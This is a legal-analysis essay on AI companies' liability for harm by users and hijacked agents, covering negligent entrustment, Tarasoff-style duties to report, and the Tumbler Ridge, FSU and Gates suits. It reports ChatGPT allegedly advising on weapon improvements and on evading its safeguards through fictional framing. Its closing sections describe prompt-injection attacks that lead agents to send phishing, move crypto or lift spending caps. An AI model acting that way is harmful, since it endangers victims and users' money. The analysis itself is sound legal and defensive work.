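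A federal statute shields gun sellers from most suits over the criminal misuse of guns, but allows suits for negligent entrustment. In *Delana v. CED Sales, Inc* (2016), the Supreme Court of Missouri therefore dismissed Delana's general negligence claim and let her entrustment claim proceed. The shop later settled for $2.2 million, according to the Associated Press (2016). Its lawyer complained to the Southeast Missourian that anyone selling something potentially harmful "now has to be a psychologist." That overstates the ruling, because the manager did not have to diagnose anyone after Delana had told him who the buyer was, what was wrong and when the buyer was likely to come in.

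### Can a sale be an entrustment?

The gun shop had argued that a seller cannot entrust something it no longer owns, and many courts agree. In 1956, a Texas court reasoned that "a vendor does not entrust; he sells his chattel." The first Restatement did not make clear whether its rule applied to sellers, and Howard reports that some courts took this as a reason to exclude them. A comment in the 1965 version expressly covers "sellers, lessors, donors or lenders," but courts remain divided.

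Goldberg and Zipursky defend the narrower rule. They base liability on the supplier's continuing power to permit or forbid the use of a dangerous thing, and they compare the responsibility that comes with this power to the strict responsibility of people who keep wild animals. Someone who sells a car or gives it away loses that power. Goldberg and Zipursky report that the vast majority of states to consider the question have held that such a transfer is not an entrustment.

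The opposing argument is that the danger comes from giving the thing to someone unfit to use it. A drunk driver is as dangerous in a car he has just bought as in one he has borrowed. Bacon (2021), in *Morris v. Giant Four Corners, Inc*, the New Mexico case about selling gasoline to a drunk driver, cites a "multitude of courts" that have applied negligent entrustment to sales. She adds that several of the contrary decisions came from courts that had not adopted section 390 or did not discuss it.

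These two accounts of the case law differ partly because they draw on cases about different goods. The decisions that Goldberg and Zipursky cite for the narrow rule mostly involve cars. Gun sellers have done worse, losing in the highest courts of Washington, Mississippi, Florida and Missouri. The federal gun statute defines negligent entrustment as something a seller does. Florida's highest court ruled for a car dealer nine years before *Kitchen*, although the dealer's agent had watched the buyer drive erratically. The court relied on a state statute that protected people who had sold their cars.

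Continuing control therefore explains the car cases well but the gun cases poorly. It also doesn't easily explain a Florida decision against a bystander who handed a man his own gun during a fistfight, because the bystander never had the right to decide who used the gun.

The dispute matters less in states that follow the Third Restatement. As the dissenting judge in Bacon's case pointed out, that Restatement folds entrustment into section 19, which covers conduct that is negligent because someone else may misbehave. But in states that reject a general duty to guard against other people's wrongs, entrustment may be one of the few claims a victim has left.

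### Hosted models and released weights

A developer that runs a model on its own computers keeps the control that Goldberg and Zipursky consider essential. It can refuse a request, suspend an account or withdraw the model. A subscription is therefore closer to a loan than a sale, and a victim could bring an entrustment claim even in a state that doesn't allow such claims against sellers.

One difficulty is that a court might call access to a chatbot a service instead of the supply of a chattel, since the user never takes possession of anything and only exchanges messages with a distant computer. A related rule, section 308 of the Second Restatement, fits better because it applies to letting someone use a thing, or "engage in an activity," that is under the defendant's control. The chatbot's developer controls both the model and the poisoner's use of it.

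Continuing control also lengthens the period in which the company's knowledge counts. If Delana had called the day after the sale, the shop could no longer have refused to supply the gun. A chatbot company that receives such a warning can still act on it, because each new reply depends on its continuing permission. The developer in the poisoning case may have known nothing alarming when the man opened his account. If it learned of his plan halfway through the conversation and kept answering, the victim could treat the later answers as the entrustment. (Whether the company must also warn the victim or tell the police is a separate question.)

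Publishing a model's weights is more like giving cars away to anyone who wants one. The developer in the worm case could not take the model back, so the dental clinic would lose in states that require continuing control. It would probably also lose in Vermont, because the developer knew nothing about the programmer. Even if everyone can foresee that some downloaders will write malicious software, that is a claim about recipients as a group, like the one that failed in *Hamilton*.

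The clinic would have a better claim if the developer had given out the weights one applicant at a time. Suppose the programmer had to request a copy, and his application mentioned that his previous employer had fired him for attacking its network. The developer would then have chosen to give the weights to a particular person despite having a reason to refuse him. A court like Vermont's could let a jury consider that claim, but a court that requires continuing control would still dismiss it.

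The availability of similar models elsewhere is also an obstacle for plaintiffs, as it is in other negligence suits. Goldberg and Zipursky cite a California case about the gift of a car, in which the plaintiff lost because they lacked evidence that the recipient could not have obtained a car from someone else. Some courts do not require such proof.

### What must the provider know?

Even courts that allow broad entrustment claims require quite specific knowledge. A ruling published by the Vermont Judiciary involved a company, Top Cat, that sold a snow machine to a man it knew was an alcoholic who had recently relapsed. The plaintiff argued that Top Cat should have realized he would get drunk and mishandle the machine. The court held that what Top Cat knew fell far short of the necessary knowledge, and compared it with Wilson's detailed knowledge of her grandnephew. By the same standard, a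 chatbot company would not have enough reason to cut off a user just because he mentioned depression, a criminal record or an interest in poisons.

The two sections of the Restatement also set different standards for knowledge. Under section 390, a supplier is liable if it has "reason to know" of the danger, meaning that a sensible person would infer the danger from facts the supplier already has. Section 308 uses "should know," which can also cover facts that a careful person would have discovered. The difference could decide a case against a company that keeps records of conversations but never reviews them.

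Courts have been reluctant to make suppliers investigate. In the gasoline case, the clerk at first refused to sell the driver and his companion anything because they were drunk, then relented. Bacon could therefore hold that a seller need only act on what it notices in an ordinary sale. New Mexico's highest court had earlier declined to make a water park's owner investigate whether its tenant knew how to run a wave pool.

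Three common safeguards give a developer different kinds of information:

**Identity checks** establish who a user is but usually reveal little about what the user intends. Weathers passed a background check, but her mother's warning still mattered. Identity checks are more useful when combined with other records, because the company can then recognize someone it has excluded before.

Account bans are much stronger evidence of what a company knew about a user. If a company bans a man for planning an attack and later lets him open another account under the same verified name, it has reason to know that he is dangerous. If he returns under a false name with a different payment card, the company may not have reason to know this. The reason for the ban also matters, since a ban for sharing a password doesn't suggest that the user is violent.

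Restricted-access programs require the developer to decide whether a particular applicant should have abilities withheld from the public. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (2025) described a program that would give a less restricted version of the model to life-science customers who passed a review of their security, biosafety controls and intended use. In February 2026, OpenAI announced Trusted Access for Cyber, which let individuals verify their identity and businesses request access for their security teams. Two months later, Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organizations for defensive security work.

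These programs probably reduce misuse, but they also make an entrustment claim easier to state. An employee who reads an application and approves it is in much the same position as the K-Mart clerk. If a convincing liar applies from a real laboratory, the developer still has no reason to know that he is dangerous. The result could be different if the laboratory did not exist, or if its listed address belonged to someone the developer had banned.

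A developer also has to consider who will actually use the access. In a Kansas case, a woman repeatedly used a man's credit card when pawning guns at a shop, and he later carried out a deadly attack in Hesston. A lawyer for one of the victims told KMUW that the card should have been a "red flag" that the guns were not hers. The shop's insurer agreed to pay $2 million. Section 390 covers supply "through a third person," so a developer could face a similar claim if it saw signs that a vetted customer was passing its login details to an unvetted one.

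### Anonymous users and innocent requests

Negligent entrustment requires a supplier to have reason to know that a person is dangerous, but not to know his name. Knapp could have been a stranger to the clerk. This weakens the objection developers will make that they do not know most of their users, though it does not answer their other objection, that nearly all requests are harmless. A chatbot company may also have more evidence than a shop does, because it has a written record of what the user asked and often why.

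Some of that evidence will never reach a human. Bacon faced a similar problem with unattended gas pumps, and left juries to decide in each case whether the seller knew or had reason to know that the driver was drunk. An automated warning that a company received and ignored would be good evidence that it had reason to know, provided such warnings are usually right.

They often will not be, which is why the second half of the objection is stronger. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 10,000 users who ask about poisons is planning to hurt someone, and that a filter flags 90 percent of these planners and 1 percent of everyone else. Among a million such users, it will flag 90 of the 100 planners and 9,999 innocent people. Fewer than one in a hundred flagged users is planning to hurt someone, so a flag alone does not make it likely that a particular user will misuse the model.

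The company can learn more from the rest of the conversation. A user who also names his intended victim, asks about doses and wants an alibi gives much better evidence of his intent. The poisoner's claim to be a novelist makes this a close case, because an honest writer could ask the same questions. The partner would need evidence that undermined the story, such as a message in which the poisoner used the partner's real name and address.

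The likelihood of misuse required for liability may also depend on how much damage the misuse could do. In *Kitchen*, the court relied on the principle that a supplier's duty grows with the risk, and said that people who deal in firearms must use the highest degree of care. A court could apply that principle to a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, and require the company to act on weaker signs of misuse. That requirement would be harder to justify for an ordinary chatbot that answers questions about household chemicals.

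Refusing customers who seem risky can also do harm. The dissenting judge in the gasoline case worried that merchants would turn away people with epilepsy or use safety as an excuse for racial discrimination. She cited a report of a gas station that refused to fill a Black customer's container because the attendant suspected arson. An AI company that treated a foreign name or a psychiatric diagnosis as a sign of danger would raise the same concern. Courts can reduce this risk by requiring evidence about what the user said or did, as in the snow machine case.

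A company can sometimes avoid entrustment liability by knowing less about its users. If it checks nobody's identity and deletes conversations immediately, a victim may be unable to show that it had reason to know a user was likely to cause harm. A court could respond by applying the "should know" standard. The victim could also argue that failing to monitor was itself careless, but that is an ordinary negligence claim, which again depends on whether the state recognizes a general duty.

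### Entrusting credentials to an AI agent

The tenant in the door-code case might try to reverse the comparison. The management company gave its AI agent the power to issue door codes. If the company knew that hidden text could make the agent obey strangers, it arguably entrusted something dangerous to an unfit recipient. The company also kept control, since it could have withdrawn the agent's access at any time.

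Negligent entrustment is hard to apply when the recipient is an AI agent, because both sections of the Restatement concern things supplied to another person, and the agent is not a person in law. Mahady also quotes an earlier Vermont decision that bases liability on the "combined negligence of both" the supplier and the driver, and an AI agent cannot be negligent. The lack of a negligent recipient may not defeat a claim, because courts have allowed claims over guns given to young children, and Delana's claim survived although her daughter was not guilty by reason of insanity.

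The intruder is a person, but the company did not knowingly entrust the codes to him. He got one by deceiving the company's system, so he is more like the son who stole his mother's car keys than a friend who borrows the car.

The tenant hardly needs the entrustment analogy against the management company, because she can already rely on premises liability. The entrustment cases can still guide her search for evidence. She should look for proof of what the company knew about this agent's weaknesses when it gave the agent these powers. Proof that the company knew AI systems in general make mistakes would be as weak as proof that Top Cat knew its customer drank.

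Entrustment may be more useful to the tenant against the developer. Howard describes a North Dakota decision that let an injured construction worker sue a company for leasing a crane to an inexperienced operator. If the developer knew that the management company planned to connect the agent to its doors without human approval, and had seen that the company's staff did not understand prompt injection, the tenant could argue that the management company was itself the unfit recipient. The developer's power to cut off access would satisfy courts that require control, but the tenant would have to prove that the developer knew these facts about this customer.

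## What must an AI company do once it knows a user may hurt someone?

A company that learns of a user's violent plans can close the account. It then supplies the user with nothing more, so a victim can hardly argue that the company entrusted the user with anything after that point. But the user may still be dangerous, and the company may be the only one that knows. Suppose an employee of the chatbot company in the poisoning case had read the man's messages, banned him and told nobody, and he had gone ahead using the advice he already had. The partner would want to sue over the company's silence as well as the chatbot's advice.

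The law treats an AI system's harmful advice and the company's silence about a dangerous user as different kinds of fault. The advice came from the company's own product, so in many states the ordinary duty of reasonable care covers it. Silence is a failure to protect someone, which the common law usually permits. For example, a diner who overhears strangers at the next table planning a murder has no legal duty to protect the intended victim, even if calling the police would be easy.

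The exceptions depend on special relationships, such as the one between the tenant in *Kline* and her landlord. The partner had no such relationship with the chatbot company, so he would have to rely on the company's relationship with the poisoner.

### *Tarasoff v. Regents*

In 1969 a student named Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at a University of California hospital in Berkeley that he meant to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. Officers questioned Poddar, thought he was rational and let him go once he promised to stay away from her. The psychologist's superior then ordered that nobody take further steps to confine him. No one warned Tarasoff, and about two months later Poddar killed her.

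Her parents sued, and in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) the state's highest court ruled that they could have a claim against the therapists. A therapist who determines, or by professional standards should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the facts, that could mean warning the victim, notifying the police or taking other steps. These therapists had already notified the police, so doing that alone does not always satisfy the duty.

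The court ruled for the campus police because they had no special relationship with Poddar or Tarasoff, even though they also knew about the threat and had briefly held Poddar. Knowing about a threat therefore does not by itself create a duty, which helps a company whose only connection to a killer is that it saw his messages.

Justice Mosk agreed that these therapists could be liable, because they had predicted the violence. He would not have extended the duty to therapists who should have predicted violence but didn't, because he doubted that the profession had reliable standards for predicting it.

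California later narrowed the duty. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a violent youth who had said he would kill a young child in the neighborhood, without saying which one. He killed a child within a day. The court held that the county had no duty to warn the neighborhood about a threat that named no specific victim. Under a 1985 statute, a California psychotherapist is liable for failing to protect people from a patient only if the patient communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. A therapist who makes reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police is safe from suit.

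Other states have set broader or narrower duties. Washington's highest court held in *Volk v. DeMeerleer* (2016) that a psychiatrist could owe a duty to people his patient had never named as targets. A Florida appeals court refused in *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991) to hold a psychiatrist liable for failing to warn an outpatient's victim.

### Section 41 of the Third Restatement

The Third Restatement treats *Tarasoff* as one instance of a broader rule. Under section 41, a person who has a special relationship with someone dangerous owes reasonable care to third parties, but only for risks that arise within the scope of that relationship. The section lists four such relationships:

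- parents and their dependent children
- custodians, such as prisons, and the people they hold
- employers and employees whose jobs make it easier for them to cause harm
- mental-health professionals and their patients

Courts can add to the list. The text does not require an identifiable victim, so the lack of one mainly affects which precautions were reasonable. A therapist cannot warn an unknown person but can still change the patient's treatment, seek to have the patient committed, or call the police.

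An AI company has less control over its users than a parent has over a child or a prison has over its inmates. It can cut off the service and report what it knows, but it cannot confine anyone. Therapists who see patients once a week also have little control, so they are the closest comparison on the list.

Section 39 may be more useful to victims. It requires a person whose earlier conduct created a continuing risk of physical harm to take reasonable care to reduce that risk, even if the conduct was blameless. For example, a driver who skids on ice and knocks a tree across the road must take reasonable care to reduce the danger. If a chatbot explains how to improve a weapon, with no sign that the user means harm, and the company then discovers what the user wants it for, the company has contributed to the danger and is no longer in the diner's position. However, the duty applies only if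 the harm is of a type characteristic of the earlier conduct, and the company would dispute that it is.

### Knowing help and *Twitter v. Taamneh*

Victims have also accused OpenAI of aiding and abetting, a much more serious charge than carelessness. A person who knowingly gives a wrongdoer substantial help can be liable for the wrong itself. The usual example is *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), in which a burglar killed a homeowner. The burglar's partner never joined him on a burglary, but for years she had kept the accounts and helped turn the loot into cash. The court held her liable for the killing.

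The Supreme Court applied *Halberstam* to technology companies in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). A gunman had killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub, and the Islamic State claimed responsibility. Relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a federal antiterrorism statute. They alleged that the companies knew the group was using their platforms to recruit and raise money, failed to remove it, and ran software that recommended its posts to people likely to be interested.

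The Court unanimously ruled for the companies. Justice Thomas wrote that aiding and abetting requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in another person's wrong. The recommendation software treated the group's posts like anyone else's, and the relatives did not allege that the gunman had planned the attack on the platforms. They mostly complained that the companies had failed to act. The Court found no duty to remove customers who use a communication service for illegal purposes, and added that breaching such a duty would still not amount to knowing and substantial help.

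In *Taamneh*, the Court interpreted a federal statute, so state courts do not have to follow it in ordinary tort suits. But the Court drew on common-law cases, and California's courts likewise require actual knowledge of the specific wrong. The Court also left open the possibility that a company could be liable if it provided routine services in an unusual way, or sold goods so dangerous that supplying them to a terrorist group would amount to participation.

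A chatbot gives more direct help than a social network does, because it composes an answer to one user's request. Proving that the company knew is harder, because nobody there reads most conversations and the model is not a legal person whose knowledge a court could attribute to its developer. A victim would usually need to show that a human employee knew what was happening and that the help continued afterward.

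### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, then five children and an educational assistant at the local secondary school. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account the previous June. Claims Journal reports that the victims' suits allege an automated system had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and attack planning." The plaintiffs also claim that two employees reviewed the account, believed she posed a credible threat of serious harm and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*).

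OpenAI admits that it did not tell the police and says it concluded that the threat fell short of its threshold for doing so. The complaints allege that company leaders vetoed the reviewers' recommendation and that Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, was responsible for the decision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, has called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologized to the town for not alerting police, but an apology does not establish that the company had a legal duty to do so.

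The mother of a wounded girl filed the first suit in March in British Columbia's Supreme Court, according to Tech Newsday's *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT failed to alert authorities before Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). Seven more suits followed in April in federal court in California. The law firm that filed them, Edelson PC (2026), lists claims for negligence, wrongful death, aiding and abetting, and product liability.

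British Columbia itself sued in San Francisco on September 21, accusing OpenAI of negligence and of designing an unsafe product. According to TechSpot's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the province wants repayment of what it spent on emergency response and recovery, and a court order making OpenAI change how it handles threats. The province is also paying for a replacement school. It may have trouble recovering its emergency response costs, because American courts often refuse to make wrongdoers reimburse governments for ordinary emergency services.

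By mid-November there were 41 suits. OpenAI and Altman asked the judge to dismiss all of them, arguing that they had no duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots. The First Amendment argument applies mainly to claims about what ChatGPT wrote, and it is harder to see how it would excuse a failure to call the police.

### Was ChatGPT like a therapist?

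Mark Stacey, whose wife was killed at the school, has relied directly on *Tarasoff*. He argues that ChatGPT played a therapist-like role for some users, including Van Rootselaar, so OpenAI had a similar duty to act on what it learned. OpenAI replied that "neither defendants nor ChatGPT are 'licensed psychotherapist[s]' under California law."

A business outside California's statutory definition of a psychotherapist could still owe a duty to protect third parties, because a court could recognize a new special relationship under the common law. It would also lack the 1985 limits on therapists' liability, which cover only those who meet the definition.

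OpenAI has better support in *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988). A young man killed himself after pastors at his church had counseled him, and his parents argued that the pastors should have referred him to a professional. California's highest court held that counselors who were not therapists had no such duty, even if the suicide was foreseeable. The pastors had offered him counseling and had a closer personal relationship with him than a software company has with a user. *Nally* concerned suicide, so it does not settle what counselors owe to other people, but it makes Stacey's comparison harder to defend.

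The plaintiffs could instead argue that OpenAI took on the task of protecting the public when it began reviewing accounts for threats. Courts enforce such undertakings, usually when the defendant's carelessness increased the danger or when someone relied on the defendant's help. Nobody in Tumbler Ridge knew about the review, so nobody there relied on it. The review might have increased the danger if it led another party to drop its own precautions, but that would be difficult to prove.

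If the messages from June 2025 named no target, OpenAI could also cite *Thompson*. The plaintiffs would have a good answer, because they are not asking for a general warning to a neighborhood, and police can investigate a known suspect without knowing whom she intends to hurt.

They would still have to prove that a report would have prevented the shooting eight months later. British Columbia alleges that it would have. A jury would need to consider what the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) could lawfully have done in June 2025 and whether the effects of any police action would have lasted until February.

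Under current California law, OpenAI has the stronger position if the claim rests only on its failure to report. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), the California Supreme Court confirmed that a defendant that did not create a danger has a duty to protect only if it has a special relationship with the victim or the wrongdoer. Policy arguments can limit a duty but cannot replace that relationship. But if the allegations about the reviewers are true, they are a good basis for asking a court to recognize a new special relationship, because trained staff studied a particular user and reached a conclusion about her, much as the therapists in *Tarasoff* did with their patient.

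### What ChatGPT allegedly did

The plaintiffs may do better with claims of active help, since these do not depend on *Tarasoff*. After the ban, Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which one of the suits alleges was easy to do by following OpenAI's own instructions. According to the description of the complaint in Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026), a customer-service article told people with deactivated accounts they could register again "immediately" using a different email address.

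The magazine later reported on Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT. According to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), it reported that ChatGPT praised an ammunition device she had made with a 3D printer and later advised her on improving it. ChatGPT also reportedly advised her on getting around its safeguards by presenting mass-shooting scenarios as fiction, the same trick used in the poisoning case.

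If the records support these accounts, the plaintiffs can argue that OpenAI helped create the danger. Under *Weirum*, the California case about the radio contest, they would then not have to show a special relationship. OpenAI could cite *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), in which the Ninth Circuit held that a website owed no duty to a user who bought fatal drugs from someone he met there. But that site's recommendations and notifications worked the same way whatever users discussed. A chatbot that suggests improvements to a weapon is responding to the content of the conversation, so *Dyroff* is a weak precedent for OpenAI on this point.

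Aiding and abetting is a less promising claim because of the timing. OpenAI's staff knew about the danger in June 2025, and the company closed the account. To win, the plaintiffs must show that OpenAI gave substantial help while it had that knowledge. For help given through the second account, they must also show that employees knew who was using it. Instructions that make it easy for any banned user to return are evidence of carelessness, but they fall well short of showing conscious participation in a murder.

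In the only significant ruling so far, on December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of most of the chat records. She allowed the parties to propose keeping conversations about weapons and explosives under seal, including some that the plaintiffs had described as containing "tactical advice and operational guidance." She also wrote that a central issue was how ChatGPT responded to someone who identified herself as a minor with mental health problems, which suggests the litigation will focus on more than OpenAI's failure to call the police. As of December 5, she had not decided whether OpenAI owed a duty.

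### Canada or California?

OpenAI also argues that the cases belong in British Columbia. According to *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026), the company says that the witnesses and records are there and that the shooting raises questions about the province's policing, mental-health treatment, gun regulation and schools. The individual plaintiffs respond that nearly everyone involved in reviewing the account was in California, and that the province's wrongful-death rules could limit some families to recovering little more than funeral costs.

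The point about money matters to the families but may not carry much weight with the court. In *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981), the Supreme Court held that less generous foreign law is ordinarily no reason to keep a case in the United States, unless the foreign remedy is clearly inadequate. The reviewers' location is a better argument, at least for the failure to report. OpenAI's appeal to the province's interests also looks weaker now that the province has itself sued in California.

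Even if the cases stay in San Francisco, the court might not apply California law. It would compare each place's interest in having its own law govern the dispute. It could find that California has a strong interest in regulating its companies' decisions, or that British Columbia has a stronger interest in deciding what its residents can recover.

Canadian law would not necessarily defeat the claims. In *Childs*, the case about the New Year's party, the Supreme Court of Canada described several situations in which a person may have to protect others. One is running a business that carries implied responsibilities to the public. Taverns, for example, owe a duty to other road users when they serve drinkers. The plaintiffs could compare OpenAI to a tavern, while OpenAI would compare itself to the hosts of the party, who owed the victims no duty.

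### The Florida State University suits

In the Florida cases, nobody is known to have recommended calling the police. Prosecutors say ChatGPT advised the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, on when and where he would find the most potential victims, and on guns and ammunition, according to Fortune (2026). Vandana Joshi, whose husband was one of the two people killed, sued in May. An OpenAI spokesman said the chatbot gave factual answers widely available from public sources and did not encourage illegal activity. Ikner has pleaded not guilty.

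Joshi's suit also alleges a failure to report. According to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, she thinks OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to alert someone when police might need to investigate. She faults the company for failing to learn of the danger, whereas the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs object to what it did with knowledge it already had. Justice Mosk would have rejected a claim like Joshi's even against a psychiatrist.

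In the suit that Law360 covered, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the plan and had no duty to warn. That is a strong defense against the failure-to-report claim, particularly in Florida, where the appeals court in *Boynton* rejected a duty to warn even for a treating psychiatrist. It is a less complete defense against the claim about active help, because a company can foresee that some users will ask for help with a shooting without knowing about a particular user, and the *Garcia* court read Florida's "zone of risk" test broadly.

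The company's point that the information was public is relevant to causation, because Ikner might have found the same facts elsewhere. The plaintiffs will reply that the chatbot combined those facts into advice for a particular place and purpose. How much Ikner's messages revealed about that purpose may decide whether a jury thinks a careful company would have designed the chatbot to refuse.

### The North Carolina suit

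James Gates filed a suit in a California state court in November that closely resembles the invented poisoning case. Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI* reports that Gates fell violently ill and months later found a handwritten note listing substances and doses, some marked "lethal." The note began with reminders to clear conversations and log out of ChatGPT. Gates alleges that his wife had asked the chatbot about oleander, a poisonous plant, and that it explained how much could be fatal and how someone might hide it.

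The wife allegedly said she was asking to protect herself, because her husband might feed her oleander. When she asked whether it would show up in an autopsy, the chatbot allegedly replied that she was asking "for exactly the right reason." If that is accurate, Gates can argue that a careful company would have designed its chatbot to respond more warily to the question, while OpenAI can argue that a frightened spouse might ask the same thing.

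The claim in the Gates case is mainly about active help. No public account suggests that OpenAI employees knew of a plan before Gates became ill, so the case has no close equivalent to the Tumbler Ridge reviewers. OpenAI says it has banned the user and given information to law enforcement.

To recover damages from OpenAI for enabling his wife to poison him, Gates must first prove that she did. Prosecutors charged her with attempted murder but dropped the case in April, citing insufficient evidence. He can still sue, because he only has to show that the poisoning was more likely than not.

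A California suit by an anonymous woman has clearer evidence of notice, if her allegations are true. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) reports her claim that her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to write false clinical-style reports about her, which he sent to her family, colleagues and clients. Her complaint, Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), alleges that OpenAI's safety systems deactivated the man's account, staff restored it, and the company did not act on her own report about him. She already knew she was in danger, so she needed the company to stop serving him rather than warn her.

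### False alarms and privacy

In *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (2026), the legal scholar Anat Lior supports a duty for AI companies to protect or warn, arguing that it would clarify an uncertain area of law. The most common objection is that companies would report large numbers of harmless people.

Human review reduces this problem without removing it. In the earlier illustration, a filter flagged 90 people who were planning violence and 9,999 who were not. If reviewers then recommended reporting 80 percent of the planners and 2 percent of the others, the police would hear about 72 planners and about 200 innocent users. Roughly one report in four would be correct.

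Whether that is acceptable depends on what the police do next, since a police visit can be frightening or dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis. The *Tarasoff* court called unnecessary warnings "a reasonable price to pay for the lives of possible victims." But a therapist who gives a warning has usually met the patient and treats relatively few people, while a chatbot company may have hundreds of millions of users. That scale is a good reason to limit the duty to serious threats that a trained person has found credible, but it doesn't justify ignoring such a finding.

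Privacy is a stronger objection to reading everyone's conversations than to reporting one that staff have already read. When OpenAI tried to keep the Tumbler Ridge records sealed, it cited the federal Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of users' electronic communications. Corley found that OpenAI had not shown the act applies to ChatGPT. Where the act does apply, it lets a provider alert American authorities to an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. But a direct report to the RCMP might have needed another legal basis, such as the user's consent.

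People may also stop confiding in a service that could report them. Griffin Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, compared homicide rates across American states and estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn victims increased homicides by about 5 percent. Patients might have hidden their violent thoughts, or therapists might have avoided dangerous patients. A comparison of state homicide rates can't show which happened, and other differences between the states could explain part of the increase. But the study gives reason to doubt that more reporting always makes people safer.

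### Rewarding companies that do not look

As with entrustment, a company could avoid a duty based on actual knowledge by not monitoring its users. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs have a claim against OpenAI for not reporting what it knew largely because the company ran a detection system and employed people to review the results. A competitor that did neither would not have known of anything to report.

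Federal law on child sexual abuse material has a similar structure. Online providers must report such material once they know about it, but they do not have to search for it. Many large companies search anyway, partly because of their reputations and pressure from governments. So a duty based on knowledge does not always stop companies from looking, although a small company with little reputation to protect might choose not to.

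A "should have known" standard, which *Tarasoff* applies to therapists, would remove a company's incentive to avoid learning that a user is dangerous. But courts would then have to decide how closely a company must watch its users, with no established professional standard to apply. Companies might protect themselves by reporting anything suspicious, which would produce more false alarms.

Companies have less incentive to avoid monitoring if the chatbot gave dangerous help, because the victim may then be able to sue over the lack of monitoring as ordinary negligence. A company gains most from not monitoring if its product did little to help the attacker and the victim could sue only over the company's failure to report the threat. A narrow duty to report credible threats is therefore easier to justify alongside liability for active help than as a substitute for it.

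Neither version of a duty to report would apply to the developer in the worm case. If a court imposed the duty only on companies that host their models, it would give developers another legal reason to release weights publicly.

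## Who answers when an outsider hijacks an AI agent?

In the suits over violent users, the manipulator was usually the chatbot's customer. When an outsider hijacks an AI agent by prompt injection, the customer has typically done nothing wrong and may be the one who loses money. The company has no record of the outsider to review and no account to close, so the dispute is mostly about how the developer built the model and what the deployer allowed the agent to do. Many of these attacks are attempts to steal money, and negligence law protects people's money much less than their bodies and belongings.

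### Why an agent may obey a stranger

A well-built conventional program keeps its commands separate from the data it processes. If someone types "pay me instead" into the memo field of an invoice, the program stores the words without acting on them. A language model has no such firm separation. It receives the operator's standing instructions, the user's request and the contents of any email or web page as one run of text. Developers train models to give priority to the operator, but this is a learned tendency that models don't always follow.

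Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers, has an AI assistant that answers customers' questions about their accounts. The assistant reads transaction records, which include descriptions written by other people. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) explain that a model may interpret such a description as an instruction rather than as data. Their security firm found that an outsider could have used the assistant to send a customer a convincing phishing message, and helped the bank address the problem.

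The developer decides how to train the model to resist planted instructions, whether to filter incoming text, and what to tell customers about remaining weaknesses. The deployer decides what the agent can read, which accounts and passwords it can use, how much it can spend, and when a person must approve its actions. A company that sells a finished agent makes some of both sets of choices, because it also sets the default permissions. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) points out that coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can already require approval before they run certain commands. The legal question is whether agents also stop for approval before they commit someone to a large payment or publish an accusation.

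A spending limit offers little protection if the agent can remove it. According to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026), researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale tested ten frontier models, and under some conditions nine bypassed users' policies and lifted the users' spending caps. A deployer would be safer with a cap enforced by its bank or a separate program, because nothing the agent read could lead it to change that cap.

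### Two incidents

In May 2026, an attacker used a message on X to trick xAI's chatbot Grok into writing a payment command. Bankrbot, a separate trading bot, carried out the command and transferred 3 billion cryptocurrency tokens from a wallet linked to Grok. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) puts the tokens' value at $150,000 to $200,000. Most of the money was returned, according to Today on Chain's summary of CryptoSlate's reporting. No lawsuit over the theft appears to have become public.

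If the wallet's owner had sued, xAI could have argued that Grok only wrote a public reply, and Bankrbot's operator could have argued that its bot received what looked like a valid order. xAI would probably have had the better argument, because Bankrbot's operator had set up a system in which text that strangers could influence was enough to move money. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* explains that the risk appeared once the text left Grok and reached the bot.

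In a New York case, a man suing the New York Bariatric Group hid instructions in a court filing that told any AI system reading it to favor his side. The judge called this "serious litigation abuse" and revoked his right to file electronically. SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (2026) describes this as the first known sanction for trying to use prompt injection on an American court. The manipulator was easy to find because the court already knew his name, and there was no stolen money to recover.

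These incidents make it harder for a deployer to claim that it could not have expected an attack. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the security company Zscaler had also found websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency payments. A business that lets an agent both browse the web and spend money now has good reason to expect this kind of theft.

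### From a planted sentence to stolen money

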